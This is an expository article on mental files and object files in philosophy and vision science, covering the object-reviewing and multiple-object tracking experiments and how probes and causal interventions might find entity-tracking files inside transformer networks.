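# Object files in vision science and entity tracking inside neural networks

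## What a mental file is and how one could be found in a brain or a network

People can keep track of a thing while what they know about it changes. The philosopher John Perry gave the example of a teacher who writes a card for each student on the first day of class. One card lists "in the first seat to my left", "blonde", "born in Ottumwa", "psychology major" and "has on a red sweater". Later that day the teacher erases the seat and changes the last entry to "once wore a red sweater". At the next lecture the student sits on the other side of the room, and the teacher uses the remaining entries to recognise her. Perry suggested that a mind keeps track of people and things in roughly this way, and *Mental Files* (Goodman, 2024) traces how other philosophers took up the idea.

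A *mental file* represents one particular thing and stores what the thinker believes about it. Philosophers have used the idea since the 1970s, at first to explain what people learn from statements of identity. Psychologists independently developed the idea of an *object file*, a temporary visual representation that follows one object and stores its recent features. *Mental Files* (Murez and Recanati, 2016) illustrates object files with the tunnel effect. A yellow ball passes behind a screen, and a red cup comes out the other side at the time and on the path expected of the ball. Viewers see a single object that has changed, even if they judge otherwise. More recently, machine-learning researchers have looked for mechanisms with a similar function inside neural networks, which raises the question of what would count as finding a file there.

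### Thought about a particular thing

Philosophers wanted files mainly for a theory of *singular thought*, which is thought about a particular thing and not about whatever fits a description. Goodman and Genone illustrate the difference in *Mental Files and Singular Thought* with Barack Obama. Someone can think that Obama was born in America, or that the 44th president of the United States, whoever that may be, was born in America. Both thoughts pick out the same man, but the second does so only because he fits the description. If another candidate had won, it would have picked out that candidate instead.

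Beyond that, philosophers disagree about what singular thought requires. Some hold that it requires contact with the object, through perception, memory or a chain of testimony. Others count the astronomer Le Verrier's thoughts about Neptune as singular, even though he named it before anyone had observed it, as whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus.

The philosophers Murez and Recanati distinguish three components of a mental file: the file itself, as a particular item in the mind; the relation that fixes what the file refers to; and the information in the file. In the classroom these are the card, the teacher's perception of a certain student, and the entries. The relation is separate from the information because the information may be wrong. If the teacher misheard and the student comes from Omaha, the card is still about her, not about some other blonde psychology major who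 really was born in Ottumwa. Recanati (2012) therefore refuses to equate a file with the information, or misinformation, that it contains.

Linguists use a concept similar to the mental file, called a discourse referent, which need not be related to any actual object. In an example from Murez and Recanati, a speaker recounts a dream in which the country had a new President, who then phoned the speaker. The listener opens a record for the President and adds the phone call to it. That record has an identity and contents, but it isn't about any actual person.

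The *SELF file* is the file a thinker has on itself as itself, and a speaker expresses it with "I". The philosopher David Kaplan imagined a man who sees someone in a mirror, fails to recognise himself, and thinks "his pants are on fire". The man is thinking about himself, yet he does not act as he would if he thought "my pants are on fire". According to Murez and Recanati, he has put the information about the fire in a file on the person he sees and not in his SELF file. A review of Recanati's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why he counts the SELF file as stable: it depends on a relation to oneself that people never lose, whereas they often lose sight of strangers.

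### Hesperus and Phosphorus

Hesperus is an old name for the Evening Star and Phosphorus for the Morning Star. Both are the planet Venus. Suppose that a stargazer who does not know this has three beliefs:

- Hesperus appears after sunset.
- Phosphorus appears before sunrise.
- Phosphorus does not appear after sunset.

She believes of Venus both that it appears after sunset and that it does not. She lacks a fact about astronomy, but she is not irrational. The logician Gottlob Frege explained such cases by saying that people think of an object under a *mode of presentation*, a particular way of thinking of it, and that one object can have several.

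*Frege's constraint* is the rule that a minimally rational person who believes a thing to be F under some mode of presentation does not also believe it not to be F under the same mode. The stargazer is minimally rational and has both beliefs about Venus, so she must have two modes of presentation of it, which are two files on Recanati's theory.

*Trading on identity* concerns what she may infer. She may conclude from "Hesperus appears after sunset" and "Hesperus is bright" that something bright appears after sunset, without the extra premise that Hesperus is Hesperus. In symbols, Fa and Ga together give ∃x(Fx & Gx). But if she starts from "Hesperus appears after sunset" and "Phosphorus appears before sunrise", she may not conclude that one thing does both, even though this is true, unless she also has the premise "Hesperus is Phosphorus".

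When somebody tells her so, she merges the files. Peter Strawson, one of the first philosophers to use this picture, imagined a machine that takes out two cards, writes a new one with both names and all the information from both, and throws the old cards away. He noticed that the machine ends up with fewer entries, because duplicates drop out, even though it has gained information. The stargazer's new card would also contain contradictory entries about sunset, and she would have to strike one out.

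File theorists, drawing on an argument by John Campbell, hold that identity beliefs could not do this job without files. If a thinker believes "a was in my class" and "b lived down the block", adding the belief "a is b" helps only if she already takes the a in the class and the a in the new belief to be the same. If she needs another belief to establish that, the same problem arises for that belief. Goodman concludes that a mind must at some point treat two pieces of information as concerning one thing without a further statement that they do.

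### Five tests for a file

The five working tests below are this reference's own. They are based on the roles philosophers give to files, but the literature has no agreed checklist.

To pass the test of a *separate token*, a system must have an item for the object that is distinct from the information about it. A teacher with two students who are both blonde psychology majors from Ottumwa passes by keeping a card for each. A shop inventory that lists "blue mug" with a number beside it fails, because nothing in it stands for a particular mug. Two rare delusions suggest that token and contents can be separated in people. A patient with Capgras syndrome judges that someone who looks exactly like a familiar person is not that person, and a patient with Fregoli syndrome judges that someone who looks nothing like an acquaintance is that acquaintance. The philosopher Sam Wilkinson attributes both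 to mismanaged files. Whether a healthy person can have two files with identical contents is less clear (Aidan Gray denies it for competent users of a name), so the test requires only that the contents do not define the token.

The test of *shared storage* comes from Goodman and Genone's standard definition of a file as a cluster of predicates that a thinker stores and uses together, presuming that they are all true of one thing. The teacher's cards pass this test because pulling a card to find a student's hometown also brings up the student's major. If the teacher instead had one sheet of hometowns and one sheet of majors, with no names on either, the facts would all be there, but nobody could match a hometown to a major.

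Information about an object can be kept together without being stored in one place. Besides his cards, Strawson described a map on which each known individual is a dot and each belief is a line from the dot to a predicate or to another dot. The map serves the same purpose as the cards but contains nothing like a folder. Goodman and Gray go further and argue for mental filing without mental files, in which the mind sorts its representations by the object they concern but uses no container. Their version suits neural networks better than the folder does, since a network usually spreads a piece of information over many units.

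In the red sweater example, the teacher changes the entry but keeps the card, which is what *persistence through change* means. A teacher who burned the cards every evening and wrote new ones each morning from what was in view would not meet this condition, however accurate the new cards were. For a later belief to continue an earlier one, Perry required a causal chain between them, so matching contents are not enough. Suppose a woman believes on Wednesday that the man near the bar is the dean, and today that the man at the podium is the dean. Even if they are the same man, today's belief may not continue Wednesday's, because she may have failed to recognise him and changed her mind about who the dean is.

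*Reference by relation* is the most contested of the five. The visual system passes this test in the tunnel effect, where it uses timing and path to treat the cup as a continuation of the ball, even though the stored colour and shape no longer fit. The philosopher Graeme Forbes discusses a belief that fails the test, namely that the official winner of the next election will be the candidate who gets the most votes. Someone can believe this with nobody in mind, and the belief is about whoever wins. An experimenter could apply the test by supplying false information about an object and checking whether later behaviour concerns the object the information came from or another that fits it better. Goodman herself thinks that a description fixes the reference of some files. On her view, a system that failed only this test could still have files but not singular thoughts.

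The stargazer fails the test of *joint use in reasoning* because combining beliefs about Venus required an extra premise. Goodman illustrates a pass with an example from Kent Bach, who remembered a childhood friend, Dick Holloway. Bach believed that Holloway was in his class at school and that Holloway said the largest number is infinity twelve. He could conclude without an extra premise that a classmate had said so. A machine would fail the test if it correctly answered questions about any single property of an object but failed whenever a question depended on two properties at once.

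The five properties need not occur together. For example, the record of the dreamt President can be separate from its contents, grow as the story continues and support inferences, but it does not refer to anything.

### The binding problem

Before a system can store an object's features together, it has to represent which features belong to which object. This is the *binding problem*. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, and each unit switches on when its feature is present. A red square beside a blue circle switches on all four units, and so does a blue square beside a red circle, so an organism with only these units could not tell the two scenes apart. *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (2013) makes this point with its own version of the example.

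The ambiguity affects more than one pair of scenes. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) separates information about which features are present from information about which objects are. Two colours and two shapes make four possible objects, and each can be present or absent, so there are sixteen possible scenes. Seven of these contain both colours and both shapes. The four units respond identically to all seven, including a scene with a red square, a blue circle and a red circle but no blue square.

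Something therefore has to mark which features belong together. In a brain it might be timing, if the neurons for features of one object fire in synchrony. Location often marks the grouping too, since it can separate objects that are otherwise identical. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls for representations that keep information about different objects separate and also stay stable and coherent over time. A network that grouped features from scratch in every frame of a film could bind them perfectly but would still fail to represent an object as the same one from frame to frame.

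### Tokens, layers and attention

Much of the later evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on *tokens*, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. (This is a different sense of "token" from the one in the first file test.) The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of *layers*. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as an addition:

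hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ stands for the activations after layer l, Attn for the attention step, h′ₗ for the activations just after that step, and MLP for a small network that transforms each position separately. Because each layer adds to the activations it receives, information from an early layer can persist into later ones.

*Attention* moves information between positions. The model computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the activation at the query's position. In a language model, information travels only from earlier positions to later ones. Given "Ana put the cup on the shelf and then she left", attention could carry information from "Ana" to "she". Vision transformers apply attention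 to image patches instead of words.

This design has no place reserved for Ana. A text may mention her at ten positions, each with its own activation, and only an experiment can determine whether anything in the network amounts to a single file on her.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually begin with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from activations. A simple probe multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights and adds a constant. To find out whether the activation at "she" carries Ana's location, a researcher would collect activations from many texts, label each with the correct location, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Success means that the location can be recovered from the activation. But a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe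 on random labels too and comparing the two accuracies.

A *causal intervention* goes further. The researcher changes an activation and observes how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it while the network processes a second input. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, the network uses something in that activation. Researchers can also erase information. If a probe reads a yes-or-no property along a direction w, they replace the activation h with

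h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w, and then measure whether the network does worse. A drop suggests that the network relied on the information. The absence of a drop is weak evidence, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route. Erasure can also leave traces behind or damage something else. In human brains experimenters can seldom exchange one signal for another, so behaviour and recordings have to carry more of the argument.

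Probes and interventions often disagree. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from a single object's patch more than 90% of the time, yet swapping in that patch from an image with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes could read the count only poorly, but replacing a lone object's patch with the same object's patch from a two-object image changed the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still collecting information from the patches in the middle layers but has finished by the final ones, so the count a probe finds there is left over.

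Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar split in very small networks that predict closing brackets. In the string ([{}]) the nesting depth runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A probe could decode depth from the activations, but erasing the decoded information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection cut it by about one point. Further interventions showed that the directions encoding depth also help determine where attention goes, so depth cannot be called unused.

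Language models trained on ordinary text also show the gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the right answer in about 74% of cases where the model had just given a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experiment split the model's activations into many features and produced two rankings, one by how closely each feature matched the probe and one by how strongly it affected the model's answers. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only for matching the probe and 1% for random ones.

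Reading "Ana is in the kitchen" from an activation with a probe is therefore weak evidence of a file. The network may not use that information, and even if it does, the information need not be attached to anything that stands for Ana. Intervening on the supposed file would give better evidence. If a researcher swaps whatever seems to stand for Ana with whatever seems to stand for Ben, and the model's answers about Ana's location, job and coat all become the answers about Ben, then the three attributes depend on one shared item. If only the answer about location changes, the three attributes do not all depend on that item. To test persistence, the researcher needs a text in which Ana goes somewhere else, and to test joint use, a question whose answer depends on both her job and her coat. Reference by relation is harder to test this way because the relation is to something outside the network,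 so the researcher has to trace where the information about Ana came from.

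## The object-reviewing experiments of Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs measured how fast people respond to something they saw a moment before, since nobody can swap one object file for another in a person's visual system. In *The Reviewing of Object Files* (1992), they reported that people name a letter faster when it reappears in the same object.

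Kahneman and Treisman introduced object files in 1984 by comparing them to police files. An officer opens a file on a case and updates it when something related to that case turns up. The 1992 paper adds an example from Superman. Onlookers see something in the sky and call it a bird, then a plane, then Superman, and "it" refers to the same thing throughout. An object file would likewise stay with the object while the description changed.

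### The task

A typical trial begins with two empty frames, one above the centre of the screen and one below. A letter flashes in each, say A in the upper frame and B in the lower. The letters vanish, and the empty frames glide to new positions on the left and right. Then a single letter appears in one of the frames, and the participant names it aloud as quickly as possible.

Suppose that the upper frame, which held the A, has moved to the left. There are three conditions:

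- Same object: an A appears in the left frame.
- Different object: an A appears in the right frame, which held the B.
- No match: a letter that was not in the preview, such as C, appears in either frame.

The *object-specific preview benefit* is the average naming time in the different-object condition minus the average in the same-object condition. If these averages were 625 and 600 milliseconds (ms), the benefit would be 25 ms. If the average in the no-match condition were 630 ms, the 5 ms difference between the no-match and different-object conditions would be a *nonspecific* benefit, which comes from having seen an A anywhere on the screen.

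The subtraction matters because any recent A makes the next A easier to name. Treisman and Kanwisher (1998), in *Perceiving visually presented objects*, distinguish *types* from *tokens*. A type is a stored category, such as the letter A or a banana, and a token represents the particular instance in view. Seeing an A in either frame activates the type, so this benefit is the same in the first two conditions, and the subtraction removes it, leaving the benefit that depends on which frame the A was in.

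Location cannot explain the difference. If the frames start 3 cm above and below the centre and finish 4 cm to its left and right, each finishing point is 5 cm from both starting points, so the target is equally far from where the two letters appeared. An experimenter can also use the same first and last screens in both conditions, with A above and B below at the start and A on the left at the end, and vary only the motion in between. It is a same-object trial if the upper frame travels left and a different-object trial if the lower frame does.

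### The results

In different experiments, Kahneman and colleagues showed the target in the same place as one of the preview letters, in the same relative position within a moving pattern, or in the same moving frame. All three arrangements produced an object-specific benefit, and in some experiments a preview helped only if it was in the same object as the target. The benefit did not shrink when the preview lasted one second or when 590 ms passed between the preview and the target. Evidence on the role of attention was mixed. Marking the target's location in advance increased the benefit in one study, but this was not confirmed in the next.

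The effect is small. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009), in *Object correspondence across brief occlusion*, measured an effect of 73 ms in a version of the task designed to enlarge it. They described this as two to three times the effect in earlier experiments, most of which used letters and a single test item, so the earlier effects were roughly 25 to 35 ms. Responses in their experiments took most of a second. A difference this small would be lost in the ordinary variation between responses, so experimenters average over many trials. The 73 ms figure comes from 20 participants who each completed 280 trials.

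### Correspondence, reviewing and impletion

Kahneman and colleagues explained the benefit with three operations. *Correspondence* determines whether an object now in view is new or continues one seen a moment earlier. *Reviewing* retrieves the features of the earlier object, which are no longer visible. *Impletion* combines the retrieved features with the current ones, so the person sees one object moving or changing.

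In the trial above, the visual system opens a file for each frame during the preview and enters A in the upper frame's file and B in the other. As the upper frame glides left, correspondence keeps the same file assigned to it. An A then appears in that frame and triggers reviewing, which retrieves the stored A. The two letters match, so the participant names the letter quickly. Through impletion, the participant sees a single frame that moved and again contains an A.

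If the letter in the left frame is a B or a C, reviewing still retrieves an A. The mismatch gives no help, the visual system has to update the file, and the participant sees a frame whose letter has changed. Reviewing retrieves only one item, the A in both cases, which explains why some experiments found no benefit from a letter previewed in the other frame. Kahneman and colleagues proposed that when nothing links the target to either preview letter, reviewing picks one at random, which would be the right one half the time in a display of two.

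The theory also predicts that stored features such as colour and shape cannot help to match an object to its file, because they become available only once correspondence has found the right file. As Hollingworth and Franconeri describe the theory, the visual system assigns a marker to an object's position, the marker sticks to the object as it moves, and the features are attached to the marker. (The marker resembles the visual index proposed by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn.) If a red object and a green object disappear and two objects reappear elsewhere, the stored colours should not affect which file goes with which object.

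### What the file contains

An object file for the letter A might store the letter's shape or its identity. The psychologists Robert Gordon and David Irwin investigated this in *What's in an Object File?* (1996) by varying how the preview was related to the target. Synonyms and associated words sped up responses, but Treisman and Kanwisher report that they did so equally whether the two words appeared in the same object or in different ones, so the speedup came from types rather than from object files.

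In further work by Gordon and Irwin, which Treisman and Kanwisher also describe, seeing either a picture or its name did prime the other in an object-specific way when the frames linked them. A drawing of a dog looks nothing like the word "dog", so the file must have contained something more abstract than lines and colours. But it apparently did not contain everything the person associated with the object, because a preview of "cat" gave "dog" no extra help in the same frame.

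Later experimenters usually replaced naming with a recognition task. The participant still sees two letters in two objects, but presses a key to report whether the target was one of them. The object-specific benefit is the difference between "yes" trials with the letter in its original object and "yes" trials with it in the other object. No-match trials require a "no", so comparing them with the others is less informative. The psychologists Nicholaus Noles, Brian Scholl and Stephen Mitroff used this method in *The Persistence of Object File Representations* (2005) and still found the benefit after eight seconds.

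Mitroff, Scholl and Karen Wynn also used the object-reviewing method to test whether object files follow what people consciously see. In *The Relationship Between Object Files and Conscious Perception* (2005), two identical discs moved towards each other, met and moved apart. Such a display can look as if the discs passed each other or as if they bounced back. In some versions participants nearly always reported that the discs had passed, yet they recognised a letter more easily on the disc where it would have ended up if the discs had bounced. Kahneman and colleagues had proposed that conscious seeing depends on object files. At least in this unusual display, the object files did not match what participants consciously saw, so an experimenter cannot assume that people's reports of which object they saw reflect their object files.

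### Position and motion before colour and shape

In the tunnel effect, a yellow ball that passes behind a screen can seem to turn into a red cup, because timing and path matter more than colour and shape in whether viewers see a single object. *A temporal same-object advantage in the tunnel effect* measures the effect without asking people how many objects they saw. Viewers watched several objects move back and forth behind screens and tried to detect occasional changes in their colour. They did better when the motion was consistent with a single persisting object. An object file would help here, because noticing a colour change requires comparing the object's new colour with its old one.

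Rhesus monkeys appear to experience the effect too. In *Dynamic Object Individuation in Rhesus Macaques*, a lemon rolled down a ramp and behind a tunnel, and a kiwifruit came out and went behind a second screen. When the kiwifruit emerged at about the time the lemon should have, the monkeys searched for food only behind the second screen, as if the lemon had turned into a kiwifruit. A brief pause before the kiwifruit appeared changed where they searched. The fruits were the same with and without the pause, so the difference between lemon and kiwifruit did not by itself make the monkeys look for two objects.

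Kahneman and colleagues tested whether colour could link a target letter to a preview letter. They used letters in different colours and moved the boxes in a single step to new positions equally far from both original ones, so that position could not link the new boxes to the old. Participants named the target no faster when it had the same colour as the matching preview letter.

Mitroff and the psychologist George Alvarez used much stronger differences in 2007. Their two objects differed in colour, size and shape, and one had a hole. When identical boxes moved smoothly to their new positions, participants showed an object-specific benefit. When the distinctive objects jumped there across a blank interval, participants showed no reliable benefit, even though the objects were obviously easy to match by appearance. This was the best evidence for the claim that position and motion alone decide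 correspondence.

### Evidence that colour matters too

Hollingworth and Franconeri suspected that these experiments had made it too hard for surface features to show an effect. In the 1992 colour experiment, the old boxes stayed visible for 87 ms after boxes appeared in new positions, which is strong evidence that the new boxes are different objects. People can also store a letter as a spoken name, separately from the colour of the box it was in.

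They therefore designed a task that hid the discontinuity and used items that were hard to name. Two discs appeared on either side of a black rectangle. An unfamiliar white shape appeared briefly in each disc, and then the empty discs moved behind the rectangle. When the rectangle vanished, participants saw two discs with shapes in them and reported whether both shapes were the same as before or one was new. They repeated four digits aloud throughout each trial to keep them from describing the shapes to themselves, and they knew that colour and position were irrelevant.

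Each effect below is the difference in response time on "same" trials between shapes that kept their original position or colour and shapes that swapped it.

| Experiment | What could link the discs before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Path only; both discs were blue | Position: 73 ms |
| 2 | Colour only; both discs disappeared at the same height | Colour: 32 ms |
| 3 | Path and colour; the shapes always followed the path | Colour: 52 ms |
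| 4 | Path and colour, varied independently | Position: 61–69 ms; colour: 37–46 ms |
| 5 | Colour only; the discs vanished from the sides and reappeared in the centre without moving | Colour: 74 ms |

Experiment 2 indicates that correspondence can use surface features. In Experiment 3, colour mattered even though the paths fully determined which disc was which. This contradicts the view that correspondence uses surface features only when position and motion leave the answer open. Experiment 4 suggests that the effects of position and colour add up. Compared with trials on which a shape kept both, responses were 69 ms slower when the position was wrong, 46 ms slower when the colour was wrong, and about 107 ms slower when both were wrong, which is close to the sum of the separate effects. The difference between the position and colour effects was not statistically reliable.

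In Experiment 5, no motion connected the old positions with the new ones, as in the version where Mitroff and Alvarez found no effect. Hollingworth and Franconeri think their method was more sensitive because it presented two test shapes at once and made participants rely on visual memory.

But the colour effects might not reflect correspondence. A person who remembers that a shape appeared in a red disc might recognise it more easily in a red disc again, without taking the new disc to be the old one. Hollingworth and Franconeri acknowledge that the task measures correspondence only indirectly, and that such an association could produce the effect. They consider this unlikely because the discs were visible before and after the shapes, so the shapes looked like temporary features of lasting objects. This argument is plausible when the discs move out of sight in front of the viewer. It is less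 convincing for Experiment 5, which produced the largest colour effect, because there the discs vanish and other discs of the same colours appear somewhere else.

Other evidence is less open to an explanation based on associations between letters and colours. In *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence*, Moore, Stephens and Hein (2010) first let motion establish an object and then abruptly changed its features. The change could disrupt the preview benefit even though position and timing still indicated a single object. Under some conditions, matching features alone also produced the benefit, contrary to Mitroff and Alvarez's findings. People's reports agree with the first result. Pirkner and Kimchi (2011) describe an experiment by Cathleen Moore and James Enns in which a moving object suddenly changed size or colour, and viewers saw two objects, the original and the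 changed one. An association between a letter and a colour could not explain why they saw a second object.

This seems to conflict with the tunnel effect, in which a ball can become a cup without any such break. One difference is that the screen in the tunnel effect hides the change, so the object may have had time to change while out of sight. When an object switches colour in full view, it looks as if another has replaced it.

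Eye movements raise the same problem several times a second, because each jump moves every object's image to a different part of the retina. *The role of color in transsaccadic object correspondence* proposes that attention moves to the target before the eyes do, and that the target's features enter short-term memory. After the jump, the visual system compares the remembered features with what is now visible and treats the object as the same unless the two differ drastically. Hollingworth and Franconeri describe earlier experiments in which position or colour counted for more after the eye movement, depending on which one people had used to choose the target.

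The results are mixed. Tas, Dodd and Hollingworth studied the tendency to respond more slowly to an object that has recently drawn attention. The slowing was weaker when two objects exchanged colours, but not when both changed to new colours. If any colour change broke an object's continuity, the new colours should have weakened the slowing too. After an exchange, each object has the colour the other had before, so colour favours the wrong match. The visual system can therefore use position and motion to keep track of an object through many changes of appearance, but surface features very probably play some part in correspondence.

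### The five file tests

There is good evidence for a *separate token*. The two frames look the same before the letters appear and after they vanish, so colour and shape cannot distinguish them, and their positions keep changing. Something else must keep the frames distinct as they move, or the A could not remain associated with one of them. Caulfield, Halberda and Green, in *Probing the language of perception*, accordingly define an object file as a representation that sustains reference to an object while retaining information about its features. This definition treats referring to the object and describing it as separate functions.

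The evidence for *shared storage* is weaker than the word "file" suggests. The preview benefit shows that a letter is connected to a particular frame, but not that the frame's letter, colour and size are in one record. The nearly additive delays in Experiment 4 are compatible with a single record containing both colour and shape, but they could equally come from two separate links, one between shape and position and the other between shape and colour. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to test whether retrieving one feature of an object also retrieves its others.

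Object files pass the test of *persistence through change*, though only over short periods. They persist when an object moves, disappears behind a screen or, as the tunnel effect shows, changes colour or shape. The longest interval in these experiments is eight seconds, much shorter than the term for which the teacher's card lasts.

If features played no part in correspondence, as the 1992 theory holds, object files would easily pass *reference by relation*, because a file would follow its object by position and motion whatever the object looked like. The colour experiments complicate this verdict but don't reverse it. The teacher who recognises a student by her blonde hair at the second lecture uses the card's contents to find her, but the card is about that student because the teacher met her. If the teacher mistook another blonde student for her, the card would not be about that other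 student. Similarly, colour can be evidence that a disc is the same one as before, but the file is connected to the disc because the viewer saw it. The experiments show what makes the visual system carry a file over from one object to the next, but they don't determine which object the file is about when the system does so by mistake.

None of these experiments tests *joint use in reasoning*. Participants name one letter or report whether they have seen a shape before, and they can do either without drawing a conclusion from two facts about the same object. The work with monkeys comes closer, because the monkeys used what they had seen to decide where to search, but a monkey that just searched where the moving object had last gone would have behaved the same way.

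## Pylyshyn's multiple-object tracking experiments and visual indexes

In the late 1970s, Zenon Pylyshyn and his colleagues were trying to build a program that reasoned about geometry by drawing a diagram and detecting its features as it drew. Pylyshyn (2009), in *Perception, Representation and the World*, recalls that when the program found a right angle, it could not determine whether this was the corner where two of its earlier lines met, or whether it had already recorded the same corner as part of a triangle. A person working on paper would have labeled the corner "P", but the program had only descriptions, and two descriptions of the same corner need not have anything in common.

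People notice different things about a scene at different moments, so their visual system has to add each new property to the right object's record. Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, considers how a visual system could do this using descriptions alone. When it noticed that an object had property Q, it would have to find a property P that only this object has, look for the record that contains P, and add Q to that record. This fails if the object has changed since the record was last updated, if several objects have P, or if the record never included P.

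The program needed something like a finger that stayed on the corner. Pylyshyn called this a FINST, from "fingers of instantiation", and later a *visual index*. He then looked for evidence that human vision has such indexes.

### Following identical crosses

If people have such fingers, they should be able to keep track of several identical objects. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) tested this in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, using a task now known as *multiple-object tracking*. Seven students looked at ten white crosses on a black screen. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten looked the same again and moved around for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds. No two came closer than 0.75 degrees of visual angle (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length), so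 they never merged.

At some point a white square briefly replaced one of the crosses. The students had to press a key if that cross was a target and do nothing if it was not. Up to three squares could appear on nontargets first, so the students could not succeed by responding to every square. They had to look at the centre of the screen throughout, and the computer ended any trial in which their eyes moved more than two degrees away.

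When the square appeared, nothing on the screen distinguished the targets from the other crosses, so students could identify them without guessing only if they had followed them from the start. With one target, the students responded to 97.9% of the squares that appeared on it. With five, they still responded to 85.6%, although individual students missed anywhere from 6% to 28%. They seldom responded to squares on nontargets, and they responded more slowly when there were more targets.

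### Could attention visit the targets one at a time?

Most psychologists then believed that attention has a single focus, which can move while the eyes stay still. A single focus might be enough if it went round the targets quickly. Pylyshyn and Storm worked out how such a strategy would have to operate:

1. While the targets flash, attend to each in turn and store its position in a table.
2. Take the next target's stored position from the table and move attention there.
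3. Treat the object nearest to that position as the target.
4. Replace the stored position with that object's current position.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a square appears, then move attention to the square and check whether its position is in the table.

The third step is the weak point because a stored position is out of date by the time attention returns to it. If another cross is now nearer to that position than the target is, the algorithm will follow that cross instead. The risk depends on how long attention takes to visit all the targets. Published estimates of its speed ranged from 4 to 33 milliseconds (ms) per degree. Pylyshyn and Storm adopted the common assumption that attention passes through every point between targets, so it takes longer to travel greater distances.

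They designed their second experiment to make this strategy fail. Four of eight crosses were targets, the crosses moved at about 8 degrees per second and changed course every 100 to 150 ms, and each target always had another cross within 1.5 degrees. The shortest route through all four targets averaged 34 degrees. At a middling estimate of 20 ms per degree, one circuit takes 680 ms, during which a cross travels more than five degrees. Its path is rarely straight, so it usually ends up less than five degrees from where it started, but it does not have to get far before a neighbour is closer to the stored position.

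These errors accumulate. Let c(t) be the chance of choosing the wrong object when the stored position is t frames old. Suppose that attention first reaches a target b frames after the movement starts, returns to it n times at intervals of f frames, and goes back for a final check e frames after the last visit. The chance of keeping the target throughout is then

(1 − c(b)) × (1 − c(f))ⁿ × (1 − c(e))

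Pylyshyn and Storm measured c from the animations they had shown. The movement lasted about three seconds on average, enough for about four circuits at 20 ms per degree. If the chance of an error on each return were one in four, four returns alone would reduce the chance of success to 32%.

The table compares several versions of the strategy with the performance of the eleven graduate students who did the experiment.

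| Strategy | Correct when the square appeared on a target |
|---|---|
| One focus at the fastest published speed, using stored positions | under 8% |
| The same, but predicting where each target will have moved | under 20% |
| One focus at 20 ms per degree, predicting movement, with lost targets sometimes recovered by luck | 39.8% |
| One focus that jumps instantly but spends 100 ms on each target | 30.6% |
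| Three targets followed in parallel, with a guess about the fourth | 78.6% |
| Students | 87.1% |

The mixed strategy comes closest to the students' performance. In this experiment, however, the square could appear on a target, on a nontarget cross or in an empty place, and the students had a key for each. A student who followed three targets and otherwise guessed among the three keys would press the target key for about a third of the squares on nontargets. The students did so only 12.5% of the time.

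Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, object that the assumptions about attention are out of date. Later evidence suggests that attention jumps between places without passing through the points between them, and that 100 ms is too long to allow for each visit. The simulation with instant jumps largely answers the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss, because at 100 ms per visit attention returns to each of four targets only every 400 ms, and quicker visits would mean fewer mistakes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the single moving focus that psychologists had in mind in 1988, but not against every strategy that visits the targets in turn.

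### How an index refers

Pylyshyn's own explanation was that each target has an index. He compares an index to a pointer in a computer program, which gives the program access to some data without containing any of it. Similarly, an index lets the visual system find out whether an object is red, but does not encode the object's colour or even its location. He also compares it to the word "that" in the thought "that is red". He accepts the odd consequence that, at this stage of vision, a person can refer to something without knowing what it is.

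On this theory, early vision divides the scene into clusters of features that usually correspond to objects. Clusters that have recently appeared or changed compete for four or five indexes. An index stays attached to its cluster as the cluster moves and changes. Only indexed objects are available for further operations, such as judging whether three dots lie in a line.

An object must have some properties to attract an index, but Pylyshyn claims that the visual system does not have to *encode* those properties to assign the index or keep it in place. *Some Primitive Mechanisms of Spatial Attention* describes a network that shows how this could work. Its input is a map on which the most conspicuous items produce the most activity. Competition between units selects the most active point and opens a route back to it. To test whether the item there is red, the network sends one weak signal along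 that route and another to a detector that responds to red anywhere in view. Neither signal can trigger the detector alone, so if the detector fires, the item must be red. The network can test other properties in the same way, one after another, without passing on any information about the item's location.

Four circuits of this kind can hold four items. To stay attached to a moving item, each circuit estimates where the item will be next and increases activity there. A critic could reasonably call that estimate a representation of location. Pylyshyn would have to answer that the estimate stays inside the tracking circuit, where thought and memory cannot use it.

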